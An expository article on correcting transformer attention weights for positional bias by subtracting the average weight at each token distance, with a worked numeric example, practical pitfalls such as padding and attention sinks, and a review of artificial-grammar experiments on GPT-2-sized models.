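# Removing positional bias from attention weights by subtracting the average at each token distance

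## Why token distance dominates attention weights

Attention weights control how a transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models, combines information from different parts of a text. Researchers study these weights for clues to what a model has learned. For example, high weights between verbs and their objects may mean that the model has learned some grammar. But the weights also depend heavily on how far apart two words are, whatever the words are. One simple remedy is to subtract the average weight at each distance, so that what remains reflects something other than distance.

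### How an attention head computes its weights

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer updates every token's vector, which is then called its hidden state. Information moves between tokens mostly through attention heads, several of which work in parallel in each layer. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers in this area still often study, has 12 layers of 12 heads.

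Within one head, learned matrices turn each hidden state into a query, a key and a value. Take the token at position j as the one that is reading and the token at position i as the one being read. The head multiplies the query of j with the key of i to get an attention score:

s(j,i) = q(j) · k(i) / √d

where d is the length of the two vectors. In models that generate text from left to right, a causal mask sets the score to minus infinity wherever i is greater than j, so a token can draw only on itself and on earlier tokens. The softmax then turns the scores of one query into attention weights:

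A(j,i) = exp s(j,i) / [exp s(j,1) + … + exp s(j,j)]

The weights of one query are positive and sum to 1. The head's output at position j is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight.

Here is the attention matrix of an imaginary head for a four-word text, with queries as rows and keys as columns. The scores depend only on distance, not on the words. Each step back from the query lowers the score by 0.69, which halves its exponential.

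| Query | The | old | dog | slept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1.00 | – | – | – |
| old | 0.33 | 0.67 | – | – |
| dog | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.57 | – |
| slept | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.53 |

The arithmetic behind the bottom row contains no grammar, but someone who saw only that row might conclude that the head links verbs to their subjects, since "slept" gives "dog" twice as much weight as "old" and about four times as much as "The". The weight one step back also falls from 0.33 to 0.29 to 0.27 down the rows, although the scores at that distance are identical, because later queries divide their attention among more keys.

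### How position gets into the scores

The attention score between two tokens depends only on their vectors, so attention cannot take word order into account without a mask or some added signal. Designers therefore add a positional encoding, and three families of encoding are relevant here.

Learned absolute position vectors are the oldest of the three methods in GPT-style models. The model learns one vector u for each position and adds it to the token's own vector x at the input. Leaving normalisation aside, the first-layer score multiplies x(j) + u(j) with x(i) + u(i), which gives four terms. Only the product of u(j) and u(i) is independent of the tokens' content. Training can make this term depend on the distance p = j − i, though nothing forces it to.

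Distance-dependent biases change the score directly. ALiBi, for example, subtracts m · p from each score, with a fixed slope m for each head. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) write the score as a content term plus a position term. An ALiBi head produces the matrix above when all the content terms are equal and m is 0.69.

Rotary encoding, or RoPE, rotates the query and the key by angles proportional to their positions. When the two are multiplied, the absolute positions cancel, leaving a rotation that depends only on the token distance p. Position therefore multiplies content instead of adding to it, so there is no separate distance term to read off. How strongly a rotary head favours near tokens depends on what it learned. *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* (Dawes, Alonso et al., 2026)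 cites earlier work in which some heads relied on slowly rotating coordinates and their attention decayed little with distance, while others relied on fast ones and strongly favoured recent tokens.

Attention still depends on position when a transformer has no positional encoding. *LayerNorm Induces Recency Bias in Transformer Decoders* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analysed a simplified transformer with a causal mask, no positional encoding and no learned parameters. Each token's first-layer output is a mixture of itself and everything before it, so the outputs at different positions overlap. LayerNorm then rescales every vector to a standard size, after which the second-layer scores tend to be higher for nearer keys. The effect was modest in simulation. With 16-dimensional vectors that shared a common component, the nearer of two keys had the higher score 64% of the time, against 50%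 by chance. With independent vectors, the effect was barely detectable. The bias depends on the positions of both the query and the key, not on their distance alone, and this matters more for what follows than the size of the bias.

Dawes and colleagues describe a stronger way for token distance to affect attention, through the hidden states. Many recent models alternate layers that attend to the whole text with layers that attend only to a short window. Suppose a window layer averages the last 64 tokens. Its outputs at two neighbouring positions then share 63 of their 64 inputs, while outputs 64 positions apart share none. Nearby hidden states are therefore similar, and a later head can use that similarity to give nearby tokens higher scores even if its own layer has no positional encoding. Dawes and colleagues measured this preference in the scores of trained models with up to 350 million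 parameters and found that it strengthened during training.

The causal mask also has an opposite effect, which favours early tokens. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that in a network containing only attention layers, the share of each token's context that traces back to the first token approaches 1 as layers are added. This happens because early tokens reach later ones both directly and through every token in between. Real models do not collapse in this way, which Herasimchyk and colleagues attribute largely to residual connections. These carry each hidden state past the attention step unchanged and so favour recent positions. Both results concern influence accumulated over many layers, so a single head's weights can favour recent tokens even when the model as a whole relies more on early ones.

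### How fast attention falls with distance

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, measured how attention weight declines with token distance in GPT-2, LLaMA-3.2-1B and OPT-1.3B. They ran Wikipedia text through each model in passages of at most 512 tokens, picked 30 random query positions per passage, and recorded the weight from each query to the token a given number of positions back. They averaged the weights over all layers and heads and repeated the procedure with ten random seeds. The percentages in the table show the drop from the weight at distance 5.

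| Model | Encoding | Distance 5 | Distance 20 | Distance 50 | Distance 80 | Distance 95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (12 layers) | absolute | 0.0184 | 0.0045 (−76%) | 0.0019 (−90%) | 0.0015 (−92%) | 0.0017 (−91%) |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B (16 layers) | RoPE | 0.0110 | 0.0037 (−67%) | 0.0016 (−85%) | 0.0011 (−90%) | 0.0014 (−87%) |
| OPT-1.3B (24 layers) | absolute | 0.0113 | 0.0048 (−58%) | 0.0024 (−79%) | 0.0021 (−82%) | 0.0022 (−81%) |

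Most of the drop happens by distance 40 or 50, and the curves are nearly flat after that. In GPT-2, a token five positions back receives about twelve times the weight of a token 80 back, compared with a little over five times in OPT-1.3B. Dangal and Shakya relate the steepness to depth because the curve falls fastest in the shallowest model, but the evidence is weak because the three models also differ in size and training. Encoding type doesn't explain the steepness either, since GPT-2 and OPT-1.3B both use absolute position vectors but have the steepest and least steep curves.

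Some of this decline is arithmetic, as Dangal and Shakya acknowledge. Each query's attention weights sum to one, and pairs at long distances come only from queries with long contexts, where each key's average share is smaller. By a rough calculation, a head that spread its attention evenly over every available key, in passages of exactly 512 tokens with all query positions counted, would average 0.0089 at distance 5 and 0.0043 at distance 80, a fall of about half with no preference for near tokens. The measured falls of 82% to 92% are much larger, so a preference for near tokens remains, but the raw curves overstate it.

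Averaging over a whole model also hides how much heads differ, so any correction for distance has to be made separately for each head. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal et al., 2019) examined the 144 heads of BERT, a model that reads in both directions and so has no causal mask. Four heads put more than half of their attention on the previous token and five put more than half on the next one, while other heads, mostly in the lower layers, spread theirs broadly over the text. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023) found a similar range in GPT-2-style models trained on artificial grammars, with some heads concentrated on short distances and others on long ones. Relative distance was the main influence on the weights in those models, even when the position encoding was absolute.

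Attention sinks do not fit the pattern of smooth decay with distance. A sink is a token, usually the first in the text, that receives a large share of attention whatever its content. Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, found that 57% of GPT-2's attention went to the first token of a sentence on average, and over 97% in some heads. They interpreted this token as a default target when nothing else in the sentence was relevant, and excluded it from their analysis. In BERT, the sink is the separator token that ends each segment of text, which receives over half of the attention in layers 6 to 10. Clark and colleagues estimated from gradients that changing the attention to this token would barely alter BERT's output, which is consistent with its being a default target. A sink at the first token is also a positional effect, but it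 depends on position in the text rather than distance, so it can distort the average attention at a given distance.

### Why a pattern in the raw weights can mislead

Grammatically related words are usually close together. In the Wikipedia sentences that Vig and Belinkov used, two words in a dependency relation (such as a verb and its object, or a noun and its article) were 3.89 tokens apart on average. An attention head that gives more weight to nearby tokens will therefore seem to favour grammatically related words, as well as words linked by any other relation that holds mostly between neighbours.

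Vig and Belinkov computed the proportion of each GPT-2 head's attention that connected words in a dependency relation. Head 11 of layer 4 had the highest proportion, 0.42. They also measured how much each head's weights changed from one sentence to another, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the same head had the lowest value in the model, 0.004. It attends to the previous token almost regardless of what that token is. In their corpus, the previous token has a 42% chance of being in a dependency relation with the current one, so the head's score can be explained by the base rate for adjacent words, without any sensitivity to grammar.

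Clark and colleagues guarded against this mistake with a fixed-offset baseline. For each grammatical relation, they measured how often a head's most-attended word was the correct partner, and compared that with a rule that always picks the word at one set offset, such as the next word to the right. One BERT head matched verb particles (the "up" in "give up") to their verbs with 99.1% accuracy, but the rule reached 91.4%. For nouns that modify other nouns, the best head reached 70.4% and the rule 70.2%. The best head for direct objects was less accurate than the particle head, at 86.8%, but it is far better evidence of syntax because the rule reached only 40.0%.

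A single fixed offset is a fair baseline when the question is which word receives the most attention. It is less useful when a relation spans many distances and the evidence is a difference in average weight. Allen-Zhu and Li faced that situation when they asked whether tokens at the ends of phrases attend especially to the nearest earlier phrase end. Adjacent phrase ends are closer together than others, and a footnote warns that without a correction such a statement might be meaningless, since positional bias "may favor 'adjacent' anything". A head with no information about phrases would also produce a high raw weight between neighbouring phrase ends.

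To remove the positional bias, they computed, for each head, the average weight M(p) over all token pairs at distance p in a pool of texts. They then subtracted M(p) from each weight at that distance and studied the residual, B(j,i) = A(j,i) − M(p).

Researchers had subtracted average attention patterns before 2023. Vig and Belinkov's score for how much attention changes from sentence to sentence uses the difference between each weight and its mean over the corpus, but they took a separate mean for every pair of positions and combined the differences into one number per head. *Effective gene expression prediction from sequence by integrating long-range interactions* (Avsec, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) applied a similar subtraction to Enformer, a transformer for DNA sequences. The paper averaged Enformer's attention matrices over 1,500 sequences centred on the boundary between two chromosome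 domains, then subtracted the average over 1,500 sequences with no particular centring. The difference showed more attention to the boundary and less attention across it.

Both earlier versions compare weights only between matching positions, without assuming that distance is what matters, but this requires more data. Vig and Belinkov had to restrict their score to the first ten tokens of each sentence to have enough examples at every position. Pooling by distance includes far more pairs in each average, but it treats all pairs at the same distance alike, wherever they are in the text.

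## Computing the distance average and the residual

Calculating the residual requires only the attention weights that a model produces on a set of texts, with no training or gradients. The arithmetic is simple, and the main decision is which token pairs to include in the average.

### From weights to residuals

The researcher chooses a pool of texts, runs the model on each of them, and reads out the attention weights of every head in every layer. The next step is to group each head's weights by token distance. Let S(p) be the sum of one head's weights at distance p over the whole pool, and N(p) the number of token pairs at that distance. Then

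M(p) = S(p) / N(p)

B(j,i) = A(j,i) − M(j − i)

Allen-Zhu and Li include every pair in which the key is at or before the query, so distance 0 (a token's attention to itself) has its own average.

All token pairs at the same distance lie on one diagonal of the attention matrix, so subtracting the average at each distance removes a Toeplitz matrix, one whose entries are constant along each diagonal. *Deconstructing Positional Information* (2025) uses Toeplitz matrices to describe the positional part of attention scores, since any quantity that depends only on the distance j − i has this form.

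The averages alone describe a head whose weights never change with the text. Dawes and colleagues replaced the learned weights with a fixed profile of this kind when they derived how similar a layer's outputs are at different distances. They acknowledged that this omits the weights' fluctuations and their dependence on the input. The residual consists of those fluctuations.

Storing every matrix is impractical. For a 512-token text, the 144 heads of GPT-2 small produce about 38 million weights, or 151 megabytes at four bytes each. The sums need only one number per head and distance, 73,728 in all, however many texts the pool contains. The program can therefore process one text at a time and discard its matrices:

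```
S[layer, head, p] = 0 for every layer, head and distance
N[p] = 0 for every distance

for each text in the pool:
    A = attention weights of the model on the text
    for each included pair (j, i):
        S[all layers, all heads, j - i] += A[all layers, all heads, j, i]
        N[j - i] += 1
    discard A

for each distance p with N[p] >= minimum count:
    M[all layers, all heads, p] = S[all layers, all heads, p] / N[p]

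for each text under study:
    A = attention weights of the model on the text
    for each included pair (j, i) where M[.., j - i] exists:
        B[.., j, i] = A[.., j, i] - M[.., j - i]
    add the residuals of the labelled pairs to running totals
    discard A and B
```

In practice, a sum along each diagonal replaces the inner loop. Holding S in 64-bit numbers is safer, because adding small weights to a large running total in 16-bit arithmetic loses digits. Dropout, which zeroes random weights during training, must be off. Many implementations fuse the steps of attention and never write out the weights, so the researcher may have to switch to a slower implementation that returns them.

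The second pass is necessary only for inspecting individual pairs. Often the quantity of interest is the mean residual of a set of labelled pairs, meaning pairs with some property under study, such as both tokens ending a phrase. If c(p) is the number of labelled pairs at distance p, that mean is

mean of B = mean of A over the labelled pairs − [Σ c(p) M(p)] / [Σ c(p)]

The last term is the mean weight the labelled pairs would have if each had the average weight for its distance. One pass is enough to collect everything in this formula, as long as the labels are available from the start.

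### A four-token example

This example uses one head and a pool of two four-token sequences. The first three queries have the same attention weights in both sequences, while the fourth query's weights differ.

| Query | Key 1 | Key 2 | Key 3 | Key 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (both sequences) | 1 | – | – | – |
| 2 (both sequences) | 0.4 | 0.6 | – | – |
| 3 (both sequences) | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | – |
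| 4 in sequence 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 4 in sequence 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Reading along the diagonals gives the weights at each distance.

| Distance p | Weights in sequence 1 | Weights in sequence 2 | S(p) | N(p) | M(p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 | 1, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 | 4.9 | 8 | 0.6125 |
| 1 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 1.8 | 6 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.2, 0.1 | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.7 | 4 | 0.175 |
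| 3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 2 | 0.30 |

Query 4 in sequence 1 gives key 1 a weight of 0.5. The two tokens are three positions apart, and the average weight at that distance is 0.30, so the residual is 0.5 − 0.30 = +0.20. Subtracting the average at each pair's distance gives the other residuals.

| Query | Key 1 | Key 2 | Key 3 | Key 4 | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (both sequences) | +0.3875 | – | – | – | +0.3875 |
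| 2 (both sequences) | +0.1000 | −0.0125 | – | – | +0.0875 |
| 3 (both sequences) | +0.0250 | 0 | −0.1125 | – | −0.0875 |
| 4 in sequence 1 | +0.2000 | −0.0750 | −0.2000 | −0.3125 | −0.3875 |
| 4 in sequence 2 | −0.2000 | +0.0250 | 0 | −0.2125 | −0.3875 |

The subtraction can change the ranking of the keys. In sequence 1, the fourth token's weight on itself is 0.3, the second highest in its row. But its residual is the lowest in the row, because the average weight of a token on itself in this pool is 0.6125.

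At each distance, the residuals sum to zero over the pool because they are differences from the average at that distance. At distance 1, for example, they are +0.10, 0 and −0.20 in sequence 1, and +0.10, 0 and 0 in sequence 2. Over the whole pool, the residual is therefore uncorrelated with distance or any function of distance. Subtracting any other function of distance instead of the average would not give a smaller sum of squared residuals. Each residual is relative to the other pairs at the same distance, so if labelled pairs have a positive mean residual at some distance, the remaining pairs at that distance must have a negative one.

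The size of that mean depends on how common the labelled pairs are. Suppose they make up a share f of the pairs at distance p, with mean weight L, and the other pairs have mean weight U. Then M(p) = f·L + (1 − f)·U, and the mean residual of the labelled pairs is

L − M(p) = (1 − f)(L − U)

For a rare property, f is close to zero and the mean residual is nearly the whole difference, but it shrinks as the property becomes more common. In the Wikipedia sentences that Vig and Belinkov used, 42% of adjacent words were in a dependency relation, so the mean residual for related neighbours would be only 58% of the difference between related and unrelated neighbours. If every pair at a distance had the property, the mean residual would be zero however strongly the head responded to it.

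Rows behave differently from diagonals. The weights of a query sum to 1, but its residuals sum to

1 − [M(0) + M(1) + … + M(j − 1)]

which for query 4 is 1 − 1.3875 = −0.3875. Both sequences have the same row sum, although their fourth queries distribute attention quite differently, because the sum depends only on the query's position. Averages are never negative, so the row sum can only fall or stay level from one query to the next. In the example it goes from +0.3875 to −0.3875. Residuals are therefore higher on average for early queries than for late ones, whatever the text contains. This is a reason for comparing pairs within the same query band, a group of queries at similar absolute positions.

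The +0.20 for query 4 on key 1 understates how unusual that weight is, because the weight itself contributed to the average. Only one other pair in the pool is three tokens apart, and it has a weight of 0.1. The difference from that pair is 0.40, twice the residual. In general,

B(j,i) = [1 − 1/N(p)] × [A(j,i) − mean weight of the other pairs at distance p]

The residual shrinks by half when two pairs share a distance, by an eighth when eight do, and by a negligible 0.05% when 2,000 do. A pair that is alone at its distance always has a residual of zero.

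The range of possible residuals is also asymmetric around zero. Weights lie between 0 and 1, so the residual at distance p lies between −M(p) and 1 − M(p). Dangal and Shakya measured an average weight of 0.0015 at distance 80 in GPT-2. For a head with that average, residuals at that distance could range from −0.0015 to almost +1. A few strongly attended pairs can dominate a mean there, which is one argument for using ratios or logarithms instead of differences.

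### Which pairs to include

Each head needs its own average. If one head always gives the previous token 0.9 and another always gives it 0.1, a pooled average would be 0.5. This would leave residuals of +0.4 for the first head and −0.4 for the second at every pair of adjacent tokens, even though neither head responds to content. Separate averages for different query tokens seem less necessary. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) found that in the first layer of GPT-2 small, a head's positional preference kept its shape as it moved with the query, and that this shape depended only weakly on the query token.

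The subtraction can come before or after averaging over heads, because the mean of several heads' residuals equals the mean of their weights minus the mean of their distance averages. Allen-Zhu and Li average residuals over all heads in some of their plots. The drawback of averaging over heads is that heads with opposite preferences cancel out.

Merging neighbouring distances into bins puts more pairs in each average, but it can reverse a result. In *Paragraph Boundaries Are Not White Space*, Xiang (2026) trained small language models with a positional encoding that numbers paragraphs and sentences as well as tokens, to test whether tokens in different paragraphs attend to each other less than their distance would predict. Xiang averaged the logarithm of the attention weights over all layers and heads, and removed a straight-line trend with distance. An early version of the analysis then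 grouped pairs into wide bins, such as all distances up to 256. On WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, this gave an estimated difference of +0.11 for neighbouring paragraphs, apparently showing more attention across the boundary. But the difference was negative at every distance from 1 to 256 in all three training runs.

Within the bin, pairs in neighbouring paragraphs were 184.5 tokens apart on average, against 167.0 for pairs within a paragraph, and the straight line had not removed all of the dependence on distance. On Python code, where the two groups' average distances differed by only 0.4 tokens, binning had little effect. Xiang replaced the bins with a separate comparison at each exact distance.

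Xiang's baseline also differs from M(p) in that it averages only pairs within the same paragraph instead of all pairs. Subtracting it therefore gives the difference between two groups directly, without the factor of 1 − f. This is preferable when the labelled pairs are common and there is an obvious group to compare them with. The average over all pairs is more convenient for testing many properties, because the same averages can be used for each one.

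Padding can distort the averages without raising an error. Programs that process texts in batches usually pad the shorter ones to a common length with a meaningless token, and the model computes attention weights for those positions too. Lu (2026), in *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression*, fitted curves to the distance averages of all 384 heads in GPT-2-medium. On average, 84% of the 512 positions were padding. In the middle layer, a power law fitted best in 15 of the 16 heads. After Lu excluded the padding, a stretched exponential, exp[−(p/λ)^β], fitted best in 12 heads and the power law in four. The typical share of variance that the power law explained in that layer fell from 0.74 to 0.16. The corrected fits also used fewer texts and a slightly shorter range of distances, so padding may not account for the whole change.

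The average should leave out any pair in which either token is padding, even with a causal mask. The mask prevents real tokens from attending to padding that comes after them, but the padding positions have their own queries, which attend to the text and to each other. In a 512-position row with 82 real tokens, about the average in Lu's data, only 3,403 of the 131,328 pairs (2.6%) connect two real tokens. Lu's data also contained each of 16 documents twice. Duplicates don't change an average if every text appears equally often, but they double N(p) without adding information.

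The first token is often an attention sink, so computing the average also requires deciding how to handle it. In a text of n tokens, there are n − p pairs at distance p, and exactly one of them has the first token as its key. A sink that receives half of every query's attention in 512-token texts would therefore add 0.001 to the average at distance 10, 0.0012 at distance 80 and 0.042 at distance 500. The amount at distance 80 is not far below the entire average that Dangal and Shakya measured for GPT-2 at that distance. Ordinary pairs at long distances would then have negative residuals simply because they do not involve the sink.

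*Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2023) dropped the first token from its measurements for this reason. Doing the same here means excluding pairs with key 1 from both the average and the analysis. The remaining weights of a query no longer sum to 1, and their total varies with how much attention the sink receives. They can be rescaled to sum to 1, but the analysis then measures how a head divides the attention it does not give to the sink. In the four-token example, every pair at distance 3 has the first token as its key, so dropping that token would remove the +0.20. The pool cannot show whether that weight reflects the token's content or its position at the start.

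The first query has a smaller effect on the average. It can attend only to itself, so its weight is 1 in every text. Leaving it out of the example would lower M(0) from 0.6125 to 0.483, but the change would be slight in a text of several hundred tokens.

Models often train on windows that contain several documents, and packing the pool the same way creates pairs of tokens from unrelated texts. Allen-Zhu and Li added a marker at each end of every string, joined the strings, and cut the result at random into training windows of 512 tokens. The median string length in their five main grammars was between 238 and 307 tokens, so a typical window contained parts of about three strings. But their definition of the distance average includes only pairs within one string.

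Pairs of tokens from different documents can make up most of the pairs at long distances. If a 512-token window contains two documents of 256 tokens each, 64% of the pairs at distance 200 cross from one document to the other, as do all pairs at distances of 256 or more. Excluding these pairs only partly fixes the problem, because queries in the second document may still attend to the first, which lowers their weights on their own document. Running each document separately avoids both problems. If documents share a window, the model needs a mask that blocks attention between them.

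### Which pool to use, and how large

The pool should resemble the texts under study, because any difference in how a head treats the two kinds of text will appear in the residual. Averages from news articles would be a poor baseline for computer code. The simplest choice is to use the texts under study as the pool. Residuals then average exactly zero at each distance, but including each pair's own weight in the average slightly shrinks its residual.

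Computing the averages from a held-out pool removes that shrinkage, but the residuals at each distance no longer average exactly zero. If the averages in the example came only from sequence 2, the residual for query 4 on key 1 in sequence 1 would be the full +0.40. But M(1) would be 0.333, while the weights at distance 1 in sequence 1 average 0.267, so the residuals at that distance would average −0.067. These offsets should be small in a large pool of similar texts. Allen-Zhu and Li could generate as many new strings as they wanted, and used fresh ones for both training and testing. When texts are scarce, a compromise is to leave out one text at a time. The program stores each text's sums and counts, and subtracts them from S(p) and N(p) before calculating that text's residuals. None of these options removes the factor of 1 − f, because labelled pairs are usually about as common in a held-out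 pool as in the texts under study.

Longer distances have fewer token pairs. A 512-token text has 412 pairs at distance 100 but only 12 at distance 500, so collecting 2,000 pairs takes five such texts at distance 100 and 167 at distance 500. Xiang required at least 2,000 pairs for each combination of token distance and paragraph distance. With a minimum of 200, the results for Python code included 32 combinations with a spurious increase in attention. Of these, 12 remained with a minimum of 1,000 and none with 2,000. These combinations had so few pairs that they barely affected the overall estimate, which was −0.772 with a minimum of either 200 or 2,000.

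The other collections of text were more sensitive to the minimum. Xiang's estimate for WikiText-2 went from −0.577 with a minimum of 200 to −0.501 with 1,000 and −0.481 with 2,000. A strict minimum also restricts the comparison to shorter distances, because the longest paragraph in WikiText-2 has 465 tokens and only 4,673 within-paragraph pairs are more than 400 tokens apart. Xiang used a minimum of 400 pairs for a finer baseline that also matched pairs on query band.

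No single minimum number of pairs suits every head, because the precision of M(p) depends on how much the weights vary. If the weights at one distance have a standard deviation of 0.02, then 2,000 independent pairs give the average a standard error of about 0.00045. That is negligible for an average of 0.1, but nearly a third of an average of 0.0015. Pairs from the same text tend to be similar, so the true error is usually larger than this calculation gives. Xiang resampled whole documents instead of individual pairs when estimating uncertainty, to account for this similarity.

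## Testing a hypothesis on the residual: models trained on artificial grammars

A single residual is weak evidence about what a head responds to. Two weights at the same distance can differ because of the tokens themselves, the tokens around them, or competition from other keys in the same text. Researchers therefore average the residuals of a group of labelled pairs and compare the mean with another group's. Suppose a head's residuals have a standard deviation of 0.02, and keys with the property under study receive 0.001 more attention than other keys. A single pair could not reveal this difference, but the mean of 10,000 independent residuals has a standard error of 0.0002.

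The labels must come from somewhere other than the attention weights, or the test would be circular. For natural text, they come from human annotators or parsing software, and both make mistakes. Allen-Zhu and Li instead generated their texts from artificial grammars, so they knew the exact structure of each one.

The rest of the pool is a poor comparison group for the labelled pairs because it may differ from them in many ways besides the property under study. Allen-Zhu and Li mostly compared labelled tokens with the tokens right next to them. Moving a key by one position hardly changes its distance from the query or its place in the text, so a sharp difference between neighbours is hard to attribute to position.

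### A language with known phrase endings

A context-free grammar is a set of rules for replacing symbols. Generation starts from a root symbol and replaces every symbol with a short sequence of others until only tokens remain. Here is a toy grammar with one rule per symbol:

```
root → A B      A → C D      B → D C      C → 1 2      D → 2 1 1
```

It produces a single string of ten tokens. The diagram shows its tree, with each symbol above the tokens that descend from it.

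```
level 1   [               root                ]
level 2   [       A       ]   [       B       ]
level 3   [ C ]   [   D   ]   [   D   ]   [ C ]
level 4   1   2   2   1   1   2   1   1   1   2
position  1   2   3   4   5   6   7   8   9   10
```

The tokens under one symbol form a phrase, and the last of them is a phrase ending. Positions 2, 5, 8 and 10 end phrases at level 3, and positions 5 and 10 also end phrases at level 2. The top level of a phrase ending is the level nearest the root, excluding the root, at which a phrase ends there. Positions 5 and 10 have top level 2, and positions 2 and 8 have top level 3.

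Each of the study's seven grammars has seven levels, including the root and the tokens. Each symbol has several rules, and the generator picks one uniformly at random. Since every rule produces two or three symbols, a string can have up to 3⁶ = 729 tokens. Five of the grammars have only three symbols at each level below the root, which makes short stretches of text ambiguous. In the example grammar that Allen-Zhu and Li print, the tokens 3 3 1 can be a complete phrase, or 3 3 can be a complete phrase of another type and 1 the start of the next phrase. Telling which is right may require most of the string. The other two grammars have up to 81 symbols at a level and are easier, because a few tokens usually identify the phrase they belong to.

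Allen-Zhu and Li trained 86-million-parameter models, the size of GPT-2 small, from scratch on each grammar. Training took 100,000 steps and used 4.9 billion newly generated tokens. By their estimate, the hardest grammar (cfg3f) can produce more than 10⁸⁰ strings, so a model could not succeed by memorising them. They compared the original GPT-2 design, which has absolute position vectors, with versions that use relative position vectors or rotary encoding. They trained each model only once and gave no confidence intervals.

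### What the grouped residuals showed

Allen-Zhu and Li used a cumulative measure to find that attention weights depend mainly on token distance. For each distance p, they took the share of a query's attention that goes to tokens at least p positions back, A(j,1) + … + A(j,i), and averaged it over all pairs with j − i = p. To look for patterns that distance doesn't explain, they subtracted the average weight at each distance from the attention weights and computed three kinds of grouped mean from the result.

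One of these tests whether phrase endings attract attention from queries in general:

K(ℓ, δ) = mean of B(j,i) over all pairs where the token at position i + δ is a phrase ending with top level ℓ

The key is the phrase ending itself when δ = 0, the token just before the ending when δ = 1, and the token just after it when δ = −1. In the toy string, K(3, 0) covers keys 2 and 8, and K(3, 1) covers keys 1 and 7. Allen-Zhu and Li computed the mean for shifts of up to two tokens in either direction. It was highest at δ = 0 and fell rapidly one token away.

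This average includes queries at every distance, which makes its size hard to interpret. In a 300-token string, 69% of the pairs are at least 50 tokens apart, and most weights at those distances are tiny. A strong preference for nearby phrase endings could therefore produce a small average.

The sharp peak is unlikely to come from a smooth positional bias, but token identity could still explain it. In the printed grammar, only one of the ten rules that produce tokens ends in 3. A head that gave less weight to every 3 would therefore tend to show higher residuals on phrase endings, even if it didn't detect phrases. Comparing phrase endings with the same tokens elsewhere in phrases would distinguish this effect from phrase detection.

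The next average includes a condition on the query:

E(ℓ, δ₁, δ₂) = mean of B(j,i) over all pairs where positions i + δ₁ and j + δ₂ both end a phrase at level ℓ

Both shifts range from −1 to 1. Here, a token counts as a phrase ending at level ℓ even if it also ends a larger phrase. In the toy string, query 10 and key 5 qualify at both level 2 and level 3 with no shift. The mean was highest when neither token was shifted. It fell sharply when the key moved by one token, but less when the query did. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest this is because the model may need to read a few more tokens before it can tell that a phrase has ended. The key's phrase ended earlier, so the model has had more text to work this out.

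The last average tests whether a phrase ending attends especially to the nearest earlier one. It covers all pairs in which the query has top level ℓ′, the key has top level ℓ, and the two are r phrases apart:

R(ℓ′ → ℓ, r) = mean of B(j,i) over all pairs with these top levels and n(j) − n(i) = r

where n(i) is the number of the phrase that contains position i, counting from the left at level ℓ. For every combination of levels, the mean was highest at the smallest r that occurred and declined as r grew. This was the pattern after averaging over all layers and heads. Separate plots for each layer showed that different layers favoured phrase endings at different levels.

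By the printed definition, r should be at least 1 for two different tokens, because a key that ends a phrase at level ℓ is always in an earlier phrase at that level than any later token. But Allen-Zhu and Li report values of 0 for some combinations, and their footnote about when 0 is impossible fits a count at the query's top level. For query 5 and key 2 in the toy string, the printed formula gives r = 1, while counting at the query's top level gives 0 because both tokens are inside phrase A. Under either count, the keys with the smallest r include the nearest phrase ending, but under the second they can also include several other endings inside the same long phrase.

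A more serious problem is that residuals, being differences, tend to be smaller where the weights are smaller. A head might give phrase endings 50% more than the average weight at every distance. If the average is 0.02 at distance 5 and 0.002 at distance 50, the residuals are +0.01 and +0.001. The mean residual would decline with r even though the head has no particular preference for the nearest phrase ending. Subtracting the average does remove the general preference for near tokens, so the positive residuals still indicate something about phrase endings. But the decline with r is weaker evidence than it seems that the head prefers adjacent phrase endings.

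### Models that attend by position alone

Allen-Zhu and Li also trained two kinds of model whose attention cannot respond to content. The distance-only model computes its attention weights only from trainable relative position vectors. The uniform model has no trainable attention weights, and the eight heads in each layer take plain averages over the previous 1, 3, 7, 15, 31, 63, 127 and 255 tokens. In both models, the attention weights are the same for every text, so the residuals of phrase endings and their neighbours would be almost identical on average.

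Allen-Zhu and Li tested how well each model had learned a grammar by comparing its predictions with the true probabilities of the next symbol. They measured the difference between the two distributions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when they match, and averaged it over all positions in 20,000 strings. The table gives the results multiplied by 100,000. The first five grammars are in order of increasing difficulty, and the last two are the easier ones with many symbols.

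| Grammar | Absolute | Relative | Rotary | Distance-only | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cfg3b | 8 | 11 | 9 | 9 | 4 |
| cfg3i | 24 | 14 | 28 | 15 | 21 |
| cfg3h | 78 | 23 | 23 | 27 | 36 |
| cfg3g | 450 | 34 | 47 | 58 | 69 |
| cfg3f | 455 | 43 | 60 | 93 | 112 |
| cfg3e1 | 19 | 14 | 16 | 13 | 11 |
| cfg3e2 | 31 | 25 | 25 | 11 | 11 |

The most informative comparison is between the relative and distance-only models, because the second is a restricted version of the first. Their divergences are about equal on cfg3i, but the distance-only model's is 1.7 times as high on cfg3g and 2.2 times as high on cfg3f, so attention that responds to content seems to help more as the grammar gets harder. Representing distance well still mattered more than responding to content on the hardest grammar, where the full model with absolute position vectors had almost five times the divergence of the distance-only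 model.

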